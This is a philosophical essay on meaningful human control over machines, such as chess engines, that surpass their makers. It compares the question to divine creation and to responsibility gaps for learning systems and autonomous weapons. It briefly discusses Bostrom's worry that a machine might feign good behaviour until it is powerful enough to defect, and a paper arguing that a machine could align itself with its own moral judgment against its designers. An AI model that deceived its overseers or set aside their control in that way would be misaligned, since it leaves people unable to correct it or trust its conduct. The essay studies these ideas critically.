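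The tracing condition adapts ownership. It requires at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold him to account for those effects because of his role. The idea is familiar from drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but we trace his responsibility back to when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive.

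One person must have both kinds of understanding. Suppose the engine's developers know that it misjudges certain endings, but assume that warning the customers is somebody else's job. The website's manager accepts that customers will blame her for bad analysis, but she thinks the engine never makes mistakes. Each has only one kind of understanding, so the tracing condition fails. The company could fix this by telling the manager about the endings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same failure in an army where programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. They add that designers have a duty to make it feasible for users to check a system before relying on it.

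This standard is much easier for the chess team to meet than the one Article 36 proposed. Article 36 wanted someone to know, in each attack, why the system had suggested a particular object. In chess, this would mean knowing why the engine chose each move, and no one on the team does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that someone understand the engine's abilities and the effects of using it. So by their account, the team can have meaningful control of the engine through its aim and its operation, even though they have lost control of its moves.

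### Which reasons a system should track

People usually have several reasons for the same action. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, in order to get home, in order to go to bed early, in order to do well at work the next day. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges such reasons on a scale from near to distant. Near reasons, such as the intention to brake, are simple and close to the system's behaviour. Distant reasons include plans and, further still, a society's laws and values. Only a reason's distance relative to other reasons matters, so the intention to avoid a crater is a near reason even for someone steering a vehicle on Mars, who may have to wait 14 minutes for it to respond.

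Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the scale to explain a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry crossing its path. The driver had taken his hands off the controls and ignored several warnings to retake them. The car would have stopped if he had braked in time, so it did respond to his near reasons. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car wasn't built to serve that intention when he stopped paying attention, for example by slowing down and pulling over after he failed to respond. They concluded that responding to the driver's near reasons was not enough for meaningful control. They also treated tracking and tracing as matters of degree, which suits designers better than a yes-or-no verdict.

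The chess team's reasons are mostly distant. They want to win, keep their customers and stay within the rules, and they have few views about where a particular rook should go. This is a normal way to control something. People who take a train intend to arrive at a certain time without intending any particular speed. When the operator does have a hunch about the rook, it may conflict with her wish to win, and she is then more likely to win if the engine ignores the hunch.

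The hunch also illustrates two meanings of "reason" that Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks earlier writers failed to distinguish. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes it will rain, she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. Similarly, the operator's belief that the rook move wins is a motivating reason to play it, but if the move loses, she has a normative reason not to.

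Veluwenkamp argues that tracking must concern normative reasons. Fischer and Ravizza's theory denies that an addict is in control when he can't act on the good reasons he has to stop taking drugs. He still has motivating reasons, since he wants the drug and believes it will make him high, so control can't consist in responding to those. If tracking is plausible because of this theory, it should concern the same kind of reasons. This seems right, and it has a surprising consequence for superior machines. The chess engine responds to the facts about good moves much better than its makers do, so on this reading it may track their reasons best when it disregards their opinions.

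Veluwenkamp then raises a difficulty about responsibility. Many moral theories hold that all reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone else in the same circumstances. Classical utilitarianism, for example, gives everyone the single goal of maximising happiness. If such a theory is true, the operator and the designer have the same reasons. A system then can't track one person's reasons rather than the other's, so we can't use tracking to decide which of them is responsible. Defenders of the account could reject these moral theories, or they could return to motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to decide who is responsible. This is probably the best choice for the chess team too, because the fact that a move wins is a reason for everyone on the team and doesn't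 show who should have warned the customers about the endings.

### From philosophy to engineering

In 2022, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tried to turn the account into properties that developers could build into AI systems. They proposed that developers should state explicitly in which morally significant situations a system may operate. The people and the machine should represent the situation in compatible ways. No one should bear more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system justify, and explicit links should connect the machine's actions to people who know they are responsible. The chess team can do most of this by organising itself well. Compatible representations are harder to achieve, because the network may evaluate positions in ways its makers would not recognise from their own chess.

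Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed work in defence, driving and healthcare and found that interpretations of meaningful human control were diverging. In one approach to weapons, designers can confine a system to limited conditions, have people supervise it and intervene when necessary, or reserve all critical decisions for a person. Confinement works for a chess engine because the game already confines it. Supervising its moves adds little when the supervisor can't judge them, and if she took over the critical decisions, the play would be worse.

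Calvert also describes a method he and his colleagues developed for scoring an automated driving system on tracing. They assess how far each person involved can exert meaningful control, then combine the results. This could help a manufacturer find a driver who needs training or a manager who doesn't know the system's limits. But the score depends on someone's judgement of how much understanding is enough, which is also the hardest question about a system that surpasses its makers. The question mostly doesn't arise in Calvert's examples, because the person can often tell when the machine has gone wrong. An attentive driver in the 2016 crash could probably have seen the lorry, and today's surgical robots usually follow a surgeon's hands.

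*Autonomous and AI-enabled systems: extensions or replacements of human will and control?* (2025) distinguishes "will-extending" from "will-offloading" systems, and argues that a system can extend its users' will, and so stay under meaningful control, with no one in the loop. The chess engine seems to extend the team's will when it plays the game they entered it for. If the team also let a program decide which tournaments to enter and what the company should aim for, they would be closer to offloading their will.

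### Tracking when no one can steer

Tracking is defined by how a system responds to reasons, and doesn't require that anyone be able to change what the system does. Suppose the chess team breaks up after strangers have copied the engine onto their own computers. The copies still play to win, as the team intended, and still respond to the facts that make a move good. The former members know what the engine can do and accept that people may blame them for it. This case seems to meet both conditions, yet the former members can't stop or alter any of the copies.

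Part of the reply is that the copies don't track reasons as well as they seem to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system's behaviour to change when the relevant reasons change. The copies respond to reasons for one move over another, but if a good reason arose to stop playing, such as people using the engine to cheat, they would carry on.

This reply wouldn't cover a system that responded to every relevant reason by itself, including reasons to stop. Such a system would meet the tracking condition even if nobody could intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven might accept this, because they deny that control requires direct steering. But they also write that tracing ensures that someone in the chain is capable of acting to prevent unwanted outcomes. Their formal definition is weaker, since it requires only understanding. The definition would be better if it included the ability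 to act. A system that has always responded well may still fail one day, and someone who can only understand the failure can't stop it, like Wiener's driver heading for the wall.

### Whose reasons count

The people affected by a system often want different things from it. The company wants its engine to be as strong as possible, while a customer who is learning chess would rather have advice she can follow. Another customer wants to use the engine secretly to win money in online games, and his opponents want it kept out of those games. No engine can satisfy everyone, so the tracking condition seems to give the team no guidance it can use.

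Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that the condition covers only relevant reasons, and that which reasons are relevant is a moral question one can't answer by defining control. They think an automated car should follow the public traffic rules even if its driver interprets them differently. Similarly, the rules of chess favour the cheat's opponents. Designers can also prevent some conflicts by changing the surroundings. A city might give automated cars separate lanes to keep them away from cyclists, and the website could block analysis of a game until it is over.

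This doesn't settle the conflict between the company and the learner, since no rule says how instructive a chess engine should be. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale doesn't settle it either, because it measures how distant a reason is, not how much it should count. The company will decide, and the engine can be under meaningful human control either way. In a much harsher example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knows a weapon can't comply with the laws of war, and deliberately uses it for an unlawful attack, has it under meaningful human control and is culpable for that reason. This is coherent, but it means that meaningful human control over a system gives little assurance to the people it might harm.

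### Understanding a better player

Tracing is the condition most at risk when a machine surpasses its makers, because it requires somebody to understand the machine. That person must understand its capabilities and effects, but not each decision. The legal scholar Dan Saxon, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite, listed what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including its range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether her staff can deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with it. The list is long, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubted that commanders could get through it without better training. But the chess team could answer the equivalent questions about their engine. They can measure its strength against other programs, test its security and stop it between moves without following its reasoning.

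The words "in a position to understand" could make the condition too easy to meet, because almost any machine would satisfy it if understanding could come as late as Wiener feared. The definition should therefore require that someone can understand the system's likely effects early enough to prevent the bad ones. The chess team has plenty of time to do this, but the general's staff may have very little.

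The possible effects are also easier to know in chess, because the engine's moves affect only the game. Outside a narrow domain, a system may have abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and people less capable than the system are likely to have trouble thinking of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that such a system isn't under meaningful human control, and that people shouldn't use it until they understand it better or have limited it to tasks where they understand it well enough. This answers the charge that their account is mistaken, but it also implies that makers may have to give up much of what a superior machine could do for them.

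### Whether control is good in itself

These arguments all assume that more control is better, at least when the right people have it. The philosopher Sven Nyholm questioned this assumption in a 2022 paper, "A new control problem?" He pointed out that we judge control differently depending on what someone controls. Many philosophers regard self-control as a virtue and perhaps good in itself, but wanting complete control over another person is wrong. Nyholm argued that the more a robot resembles a human, the more problematic it becomes to want complete control over it, at least because of what the relationship represents.

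Nyholm's symbolic point applies even if a robot with a human face has no feelings and controlling it wrongs nobody. People may reasonably dislike a machine built to look like a person and obey like a slave. This gives makers a reason not to build such machines, but only a weak reason to give up control of one that could hurt somebody. If the machine did have interests of its own, the objection to controlling it completely would be much stronger, and its makers would have to weigh those interests against other people's safety.

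The chess engine doesn't look or act like a person, so Nyholm's worry hardly applies to it. His favourable case may fit better. If Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are right to treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, controlling the engine is closer to self-control than to ruling over someone else.

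## The comparison with divine creation

Religious believers were asking what a maker controls long before anyone built a machine that could play games. Jews, Christians and Muslims traditionally hold that God made everything and that nothing would exist without him, but they also hold that people often do what he forbids. They have had to explain how a creature can depend entirely on its maker and still act against his wishes. Wiener compared this problem to Samuel's situation, and asked in *God and Golem, Inc.* whether any creator could "play a significant game with his own creature".

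### Wiener's limited creator

Wiener found such a game in the Book of Job and in Milton's *Paradise Lost*, both of which he read as games between God and the Devil for human souls. In Job, Satan tells God that Job is devout only because he is prosperous, and God lets Satan ruin Job to find out. In *Paradise Lost*, Satan leads a rebellion of angels, loses, and sets out to corrupt the first humans. In orthodox Jewish and Christian belief the Devil is one of God's creatures, since otherwise the universe would contain two independent powers, as the Manichaeans thought. So God is playing against something he made, and all its abilities seem to come from him.

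Wiener argued that a game between God and the Devil makes little sense if God is omnipotent and omniscient, because only a fool would play against such an opponent and the Devil is no fool. But if God needs thunderbolts to put down a rebellion, he is merely very strong, and the war in heaven might have ended with the Devil on the throne. Wiener made a similar point about board games. Noughts and crosses is dull because people know the best reply to every move. Chess and checkers also have a best policy, which nobody in Wiener's day had worked out, but an omniscient God would know it and find those games just as dull.

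Wiener therefore set omnipotence aside. He thought words such as "omnipotent" express reverence and aren't exact claims. He compared the puzzles they cause to dividing infinity by infinity, which can give 1, zero or infinity depending on how the two quantities grow. He suggested that someone who builds a game-playing machine takes on the role of a "limited creator". Such a creator can clearly play a significant game with his creature, because Samuel played one against his program and lost. Wiener granted that in one sense Samuel had built in all the program's intelligence, but argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its habits, he should have had no trouble beating it.

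The two religious works support this less well than Wiener thought. God first forbids Satan to touch Job's body and later forbids him to take Job's life, and Satan obeys both times. Milton writes that Satan could leave the burning lake only because heaven permitted it, and Satan's war in heaven ends as soon as God sends his Son, who doesn't use his full strength. In both stories Satan chooses his own moves, while God decides how far the game may go. Wiener needed a limited creator for a game the creator could lose, but a creature can make moves its maker doesn't choose even when the maker is certain to win.

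God is also said in Genesis to have made man in his own image, and Wiener argued that machines can make other machines in theirs. He distinguished a pictorial image, which looks like the original, from an operative image, which does what the original does. In his scheme, an unknown machine and an adjustable one receive the same random electrical signal, and measurements of how their outputs match are used to tune the adjustable machine until it behaves like the other. But an exact copy of Samuel would have played checkers no better than Samuel, and his program overtook him because it learned. Wiener noted that a learning machine takes part of its playing style from its opponents, so its maker isn't the only one who shapes it.

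The golem of the title appears in the book only briefly. According to legend, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague made a man out of clay in the sixteenth century and brought it to life. Wiener called the machine its modern counterpart. In a popular version that Wiener didn't retell, the golem has a slip of paper with God's name on it in its mouth, and the rabbi forgets to remove it before the Sabbath. The golem runs wild, then collapses when he takes the slip out. This golem is strong but not clever, and the rabbi knows how to stop it. The story illustrates control of operation, which Samuel kept, better than control of moves, which he lost.

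Wiener was more interested in sorcery, by which he meant using great powers for base purposes. He accused people he called gadget worshippers of something like it, because they wanted servants that never questioned an order. He argued that people usually pursue a goal by comparing their progress with what they expected, so they can turn back before it is too late. They lose this chance if the feedback is inside a machine that they can't inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle that let him take over. He also thought fail-safe devices were not enough, since engineers can design them only for dangers they have already recognised.

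### Making something one can't control

Nine years before Wiener's book, the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie (1955) raised a similar question in *Evil and Omnipotence*, without setting omnipotence aside. Can an omnipotent being make things that he can't control afterwards? If he can, then once he has made one, his power is limited because he can't control it. If he can't, his power is already limited. Either way he seems not to be omnipotent. Mackie added that the question is a proper one, because it makes sense to say that a mechanic has made a machine he can't control.

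Someone who believes that God determines everything might reply that a maker always determines what his product does. A mechanic does this by choosing the product's materials and structure, though he may not foresee the results, whereas God also foresees them. Mackie granted this but thought it beside the point, because he was asking whether the maker can control the product afterwards. Samuel made the same argument about machines when he told Wiener that nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, but Mackie had already explained why it doesn't settle the question of control.

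Mackie's answer works better for the mechanic than for God. Someone who knows exactly what would follow from every design can choose one that produces the result he wants, if any would, and will never need to correct it. The mechanic can't do this because he doesn't know what will follow from his designs.

Mackie resolved the paradox by comparing God to a parliament. He asked whether the British parliament, which was legally sovereign in Australia in 1899, could have passed a law that ended its sovereignty there by 1933. He distinguished the power to make laws for people from the power to make laws about what parliament itself may do. A parliament with unlimited power over its own rules can use it to take away the powers of later parliaments. Similarly, he distinguished unlimited power to act from unlimited power to decide what powers things have. God might once have had the second power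 and used it to make creatures independent of him, after which he would no longer have had unlimited power to act. Mackie concluded that no being that continues through time can have both kinds of power throughout.

A programmer who gives away copies of his work also uses one power to end another, but he keeps both until he does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* makes this point about the best-known version of the paradox, in which God makes a stone too heavy for him to lift. A being who could make such a stone might stay omnipotent forever by choosing not to make it.

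In 1963 the philosopher George Mavrodes proposed a quicker solution. He argued that if God is omnipotent, a stone God can't lift is a stone an omnipotent being can't lift, which is a contradiction like a square circle. Nobody thinks God is weak because he can't draw a square circle. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "a stone its creator cannot lift" contains no contradiction. A builder with enough concrete can make one. Mavrodes explained why God can't make the stone, but the task is still possible for other makers.

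Geach, in *Omnipotence* (1973), accepted that conclusion and denied that it should trouble a Christian. His example was making something that its maker can't afterwards destroy, which he said some people have done. He rejected the attempt to present God's inability as a strength by saying that God can destroy anything he can make. That is a claim about each thing God makes, Geach argued, whereas the original question was about a single feat, which people can still perform and God can't.

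Geach thought it was a mistake to define God's power as the ability to do everything. He preferred the word "almighty", meaning having power over all things. An almighty God is the source of any power a creature has and maintains it only as long as he chooses, so no creature can compete with him, even unsuccessfully. Geach argued that a Christian must believe this to trust God's promises, and for the same reason must believe that God can't break them and therefore can't do everything.

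If Geach is right, there was never a game the Devil could win. His distinction between being able to do things and having power over them also applies to machines, because being able to do more can leave someone with less power over the machines he builds. A mechanic who can build a machine he can't control has an ability that Geach's God lacks, but he might be better off without it.

### Depending on God at every moment

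A maker who can cut off a machine's electricity has some control over it. Many theologians think creatures depend on God much more than a machine depends on electricity, because he has to keep them in existence at every moment. They disagree about what this lets him control. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three views, which are easiest to see in a medieval example of fire burning cotton.

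Occasionalists, such as the French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche, think God is the only real cause. They think fire has no power to burn anything, and that when fire touches cotton, God burns the cotton. Conservationists think God keeps the fire in existence, but the fire burns the cotton by its own power. Concurrentists hold an intermediate view. As Reasonable Faith's *Doctrine of Creation (Part 9)* explains, they think God is a cause of everything that happens, but not the only one. On this view, the fire does burn the cotton, but it can do so only because God acts with it.

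On all three views the fire would vanish without God, but they differ over what he would have to do to stop it burning. In the Book of Daniel, King Nebuchadnezzar throws three men into a furnace and they come out unharmed. The Spanish Jesuit Francisco Suárez used the story to defend concurrence. If fire burns by its own power, God would have had to shield the men or overcome the fire, but if fire needs his cooperation, he only had to withhold it. An occasionalist has even less to explain, because on that view God just didn't burn them.

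Mere conservation is the closest fit for machines. A checkers program needs electricity to run, but the power station doesn't determine its moves. Something like occasionalism was true of the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. Because the player controlled every move, the machine could never have beaten him.

Defenders of complete divine control face a related problem. Vander Laan, in *Persistence and Divine Conservation*, starts from the plausible idea that if something lasts through time, its earlier existence must help to cause its later existence. If God is the sole cause of a creature's existence at each moment, then nothing except God lasts. *Creation and Conservation Once More* describes a similar result, which Philip Quinn drew from one definition of continuous creation. God would make a new individual at every instant, and none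 of them would exist long enough to do anything, including play a game against God.

### Foreseeing what a free creature will do

Even if creatures act by their own powers, God might steer them by knowing what they will do. The Roman philosopher Boethius thought that God exists outside time and sees the past, present and future all at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence*, this may let God know everything, but it doesn't help him decide what to create, since his knowledge of what people freely do depends on their doing it. Wiener's engineer has the same problem simply because he understands his machine only after it has acted.

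Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, thought that before God creates anything, he knows what every free creature he could make would do in any circumstances. Molina called this middle knowledge because it lies between God's knowledge of what must or could be the case and his knowledge of what he has decided to bring about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man deciding whether to go to a concert. Suppose that in his current circumstances he would freely decide to go, but that if a friend were visiting, he would freely stay at home. God can get him to stay at home by arranging the visit. But God can't leave the circumstances as they are and have him freely stay at home, although that outcome is logically possible. Molina's followers call the outcomes that God can arrange feasible, and not every possible outcome is feasible.

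This gives God much control, because nothing has to happen unless he has considered and allowed it. But that control is still incomplete by Dennett's definition. If the man would freely go to the concert whatever the circumstances, God cannot get him to stay at home freely and can only decide whether to create him.

Critics ask how God could come by such knowledge. He can't deduce it, because free choices aren't necessary truths, and before creation he has nobody to observe. Engineers, by contrast, can run a program in thousands of positions before they release it, but they know only what it does in those positions and whatever they can infer from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Jonathan Kvanvig in which God reasons a little like this. God supposes that he does something and infers what he can about the results, but sometimes lacks the information to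 go further.

Open theists give up more, because they think that God, like us, has to wait to learn for certain what free creatures will do. He can estimate probabilities, persuade people and arrange their circumstances, but he still takes risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these risks multiply. If a plan needs twenty people to choose well, and each independently has a 95% chance of doing so (the numbers are invented), the plan has only about a 36% chance of success.

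This calculation assumes that God makes his plan and then waits. The American philosopher William James had suggested a better picture in 1884. An expert playing chess against a novice can't foresee the novice's moves, but he knows which moves are possible and how to answer each one, so he can still be sure of winning. Similarly, God might guide history to the end he wants without controlling or foreseeing each free choice.

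James's picture is weak as theology because a chess player can force a win, but God can't force people to love him freely. The picture has a more serious weakness for the makers of machines, because it depends on the creator being the better player. The expert can leave the novice free because he knows how to repair any damage. Samuel was in the novice's position once his program played better than he did.

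### Giving up control on purpose

Some theologians think that God could have controlled everything people do but had a good reason not to. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher, developed this idea in the 1970s as a reply to the problem of evil, which is that a good and all-powerful God would seem to prevent evil. In Plantinga's free will defence, a world with free creatures may be more valuable than one without them, and God can't give people freedom and also make sure they never misuse it. Milton's God similarly says he made Adam "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

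Mackie had already objected to this kind of argument in 1955. He argued that if a person can freely choose the good once, there is no contradiction in his freely choosing it every time, so an omnipotent God could have made people who always freely do right. Plantinga agreed that such people are possible but denied that God could guarantee them. Caesar could have freely decided not to cross the Rubicon, but if God had caused him to decide this, he wouldn't have decided freely. Plantinga added that, for all we know, every person God could have created would have gone wrong at least once. He didn't need to show that this is true, only that it is possible, because he was answering the charge that God and evil can't both exist.

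The dispute depends on what freedom is. Plantinga thinks a free choice can't have a cause that settles it in advance. Mackie thought a choice that doesn't come from a person's character is random, and he couldn't see why randomness would be worth so much evil. If free choices can come from a God-given character, as compatibilists believe, then God could have given everyone a better character, and Plantinga's reply fails.

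Mackie also asked why God doesn't intervene when he sees people beginning to choose badly and leave them alone otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one possible answer, that freedom would be a sham if bad choices could never have their intended effects. This seems right up to a point, but it doesn't explain why people must be able to do so much harm, since parents can let their children make mistakes and still keep them away from busy roads.

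Aslantatar (2025), in *A new problem of evil?*, asks whether one might defend the autonomy of AI systems in the same way, even when it leads to harm. This defense surely fails for a game program. Defenders of free will think that freedom is valuable in itself, or that love is worth more when people give it freely. Samuel let his program choose its moves because it chose them well. If he had been able to identify its blunders, he could have corrected them all without losing anything of value.

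The defence might apply better to a machine that was a genuine moral agent. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are objective moral truths, such a machine could recognise them and voluntarily align itself with them, whether or not its designers liked the result. But the paper accepts that a free agent must be able to do wrong. The problem of evil arises because human beings do wrong even though they can often tell right from wrong. Designers who gave up control of a machine in the hope that it would choose to behave well would be taking the risk that open theists say God took, without God's ability to put things right.

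### The goddess who designs a person

In his 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*, the philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a maker who never intervenes and seems to get exactly what she wants. The goddess Diana lives in a deterministic universe, where the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She knows the laws and the present state of the world completely, so she works out which zygote, or fertilised egg, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She creates that zygote in a woman called Mary. It grows into Ernie, who is rational and self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks the matter over, decides for his own reasons to do what Diana planned, and does it.

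According to the argument, Ernie isn't responsible for his action, because Diana arranged for him to do it. But in a deterministic universe, every ordinary zygote also leads inevitably to what the resulting person does, and the way Ernie's zygote came about makes no important difference. So if determinism is true, nobody is responsible for anything.

A hard-line reply accepts that Ernie is like everyone else in a deterministic universe and insists that he is responsible. John Martin Fischer defended this view in 2011 by imagining that Ernie's parents conceive him by accident and that he later does the same thing for the same reasons. If we think he is responsible in that case, it is hard to see why Diana's intentions thirty years earlier should excuse him in the original case. A soft-line reply accepts that Diana's plan undermines Ernie's responsibility but denies that ordinary people are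 in his position. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias argued in 2017 that Diana's intention is the true source of Ernie's action, roughly because it would have led to the same action under many different conditions. She would have built a different zygote if she had needed to in order to produce the same action, whereas ordinary causes in the distant past are not part of a plan that could be adjusted.

Each reply has an unwelcome implication. Fischer must accept that we can blame a man for doing exactly what someone designed him to do. Deery and Nahmias must accept that two men with the same thoughts and abilities can differ in responsibility because of something that happened before they were born.

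Deery and Nahmias nevertheless give a good reason to say that Diana controls what Ernie does. If she had wanted something else done, she could have built a different person who would do it. Her control doesn't require Ernie to be stupid or to lack self-control, and on Fischer's view he is still morally responsible for what he does. She also doesn't need to watch him, because she knows in advance everything that will affect what he does and accounts for it when she creates him.

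### How far the comparison holds

In theology, God knows more than his creatures about everything, but the makers of a strong chess program know less about chess than it does, or at least can't play as well. In this respect the machine is more like God than its makers are. In an article for the IEET, an American institute that studies emerging technologies, John Danaher compares God with a superintelligent machine. Some theists reply to the problem of evil that God's reasons may be beyond us, so our failure to see a justification for suffering is weak evidence that there is none. Danaher finds a similar argument in Nick Bostrom's warning that a machine might behave well only until it is powerful enough to stop doing so, which would make its good behaviour weak evidence of good aims. He thinks both arguments cause problems because they cast doubt on our ordinary ways of learning from evidence.

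Someone who sees a chess engine give up its queen may wonder whether there is a reason for the move that he can't see, but he can settle the question by waiting to see who wins. People who wonder whether God has a reason for an earthquake can't settle it this way, and the general with Wiener's missile machine could do so only when it was too late.

The comparison also fails because the two makers lack control for different reasons. In the free will defence, God could have kept control but chose to give it up. Samuel chose to build a program that learned, but he didn't choose to lose the ability to pick out its bad moves. A maker can't recover that ability if his creature will always be better than he is.

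Being a creator also doesn't carry the same significance in both cases. Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, suggests using our judgements about one case to test those about the other. If we think that an AI system wouldn't owe its makers worship, for example, this is some evidence that people don't owe God worship merely because he made them. Brecka writes about obligations, but the same test is useful for control. If making a machine isn't enough to control it, God's control over people must also rest on something more than having made them.

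Most theologians think people depend on God more completely than any program depends on its author, yet they don't treat that dependence as enough for control. This is a problem for Samuel's reply to Wiener. To explain God's control, occasionalists add that God does everything himself, Molina adds that God knows what each creature would do in any situation, and Geach adds that nobody can frustrate God's will. A programmer who claims to control his program's moves also needs to say what gives him that control, besides the program's dependence on him.

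The comparison also explains a limit on control that doesn't come from a lack of power. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Erik Wielenberg proposes that a being is omnipotent if lack of power is never even part of the reason it fails to bring something about. If God can't make Caesar freely stay on his side of the Rubicon, that is because a choice God made for Caesar wouldn't be free. Similarly, Samuel couldn't make a move the best one by dictating it. But a better player could have found the best move and dictated it, while on Plantinga's view no amount of knowledge would let God cause a free choice.

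Diana doesn't need a handle like the one Wiener wanted in his car, because she knows everything her design will lead to before she builds it. People who train a machine to play better than they can don't have this knowledge. They can test the machine and choose its aim, but they also need to be able to step in later to deal with whatever they failed to foresee.

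## Who is responsible for what the machine does

When Samuel's program blundered, it only lost a game of checkers, so nobody had to ask who was responsible. A machine that diagnoses cancer or chooses military targets can do serious harm, and its makers may be no better than Samuel at spotting its mistakes. Some philosophers have concluded that nobody is responsible for some of this harm. They call this a responsibility gap, where it would be fitting to hold someone responsible but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

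In this debate, "responsible" can mean answerable, blameworthy or legally liable. Someone is answerable for a harm if other people are entitled to ask her to explain and justify her part in it. She is blameworthy if they are also entitled to resent her for it. Legal liability is separate from both, because a law can make a company pay for damage that was nobody's fault.

### Two meanings of autonomy

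Engineers call a machine autonomous if it operates without intervention. In ethics, a person is autonomous if she governs herself by her own reasons. A thermostat is autonomous only in the first sense, because it has no reasons. A prisoner who refuses to inform on his friends may be autonomous in the second sense, even though guards interfere with almost everything he does. Waser (2013) distinguishes operational autonomy, which a tool can have, from volitional autonomy, which requires intentions or goals. He complains that neither the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons nor Human Rights Watch's case against such weapons makes this distinction.

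People who overlook it can easily slide into a bad argument:

1. If an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does.
2. This machine acts autonomously.
3. So nobody else is responsible for what it does.

One argument for clearing designers of responsibility has two premises. The first is that nobody else is responsible for what an agent does autonomously, and the second is that the machine acts autonomously. The first premise sounds right for an adult who makes up her own mind, but the evidence for the second usually shows only that the machine works unsupervised. If "autonomously" means "without intervention" in both premises, the first is false, because a man who sets a spring gun for burglars is responsible for the injuries even if he is asleep when it goes off. If the word means "for its own reasons" in both, defenders of the argument have to show that the machine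 has reasons of its own. Even then the first premise is too strong, since a woman who hires a killer is responsible for the murder although the killer chose freely.

### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument for a gap doesn't depend on this confusion. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, uses only the engineers' sense of autonomy and makes no claim that machines have a will. His argument has roughly these steps:

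1. A person is responsible for something only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. The makers of a machine that learns can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
3. Its operators often can't either, because it has more information than they do or acts too fast for them.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

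The first step fits how we treat ordinary machines. Matthias thinks a manufacturer transfers control of a product to the operator by giving her instructions that explain what to expect from it. If she burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

For the second step, Matthias describes how programmers gradually lose control as their methods change. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and fix any error in it, but one who trains a neural network can only test its behaviour. With reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and adjusts to the results, the machine may keep learning while in use, and it has to make some mistakes to learn. His example is a set of lifts that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day a lift leaves an executive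 waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it couldn't have predicted or prevented this wait.

The third step covers cases where supervision is impossible or pointless. Nobody can follow sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building in real time, and a diagnostic machine for remote areas exists because no expert is there to check it. Matthias thinks we can't realistically give such machines up, so we have to deal with the gap in our morals and laws.

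Matthias has good evidence that makers lose control of a machine's moves. His conclusion follows only if responsibility requires control of that kind. He considers the reply that a manufacturer may know statistically how its lifts perform, for example that 97% of them run within 1% of the best possible performance. He rejects it because a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for results they could predict only statistically. A restaurant that leaves its fish out of the fridge is to blame when a customer falls ill, even though it couldn't tell which customer that would be.

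It is also unclear why the lift creates a gap when other accidents don't. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars by a radio signal that takes twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, and he finds nothing troubling in this.

Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) explains the difference. A gap arises if an agent that can act but can't bear responsibility does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human would have been responsible for doing the same thing. No such agent made the decision that lost the remotely steered vehicle. Himmelreich notes that his definition also covers harm done by animals, which makes him doubt that gaps are always a problem.

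### Sparrow on weapons

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a gap in responsibility would make some weapons impermissible. In his example, a pilotless aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

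In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow argues that the programmers of an autonomous weapon are not responsible for what it does unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. More importantly, they built the machine to learn and choose for itself, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

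The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, and that holding the officer responsible becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous.

The remaining candidate is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks that we can hold someone responsible only if we can punish them, and that punishment has to make them suffer. We could dock a robot's wages or lock it up, but this would be punishment only if we would owe the robot an apology and compensation if we later found it innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare us the deaths of soldiers.

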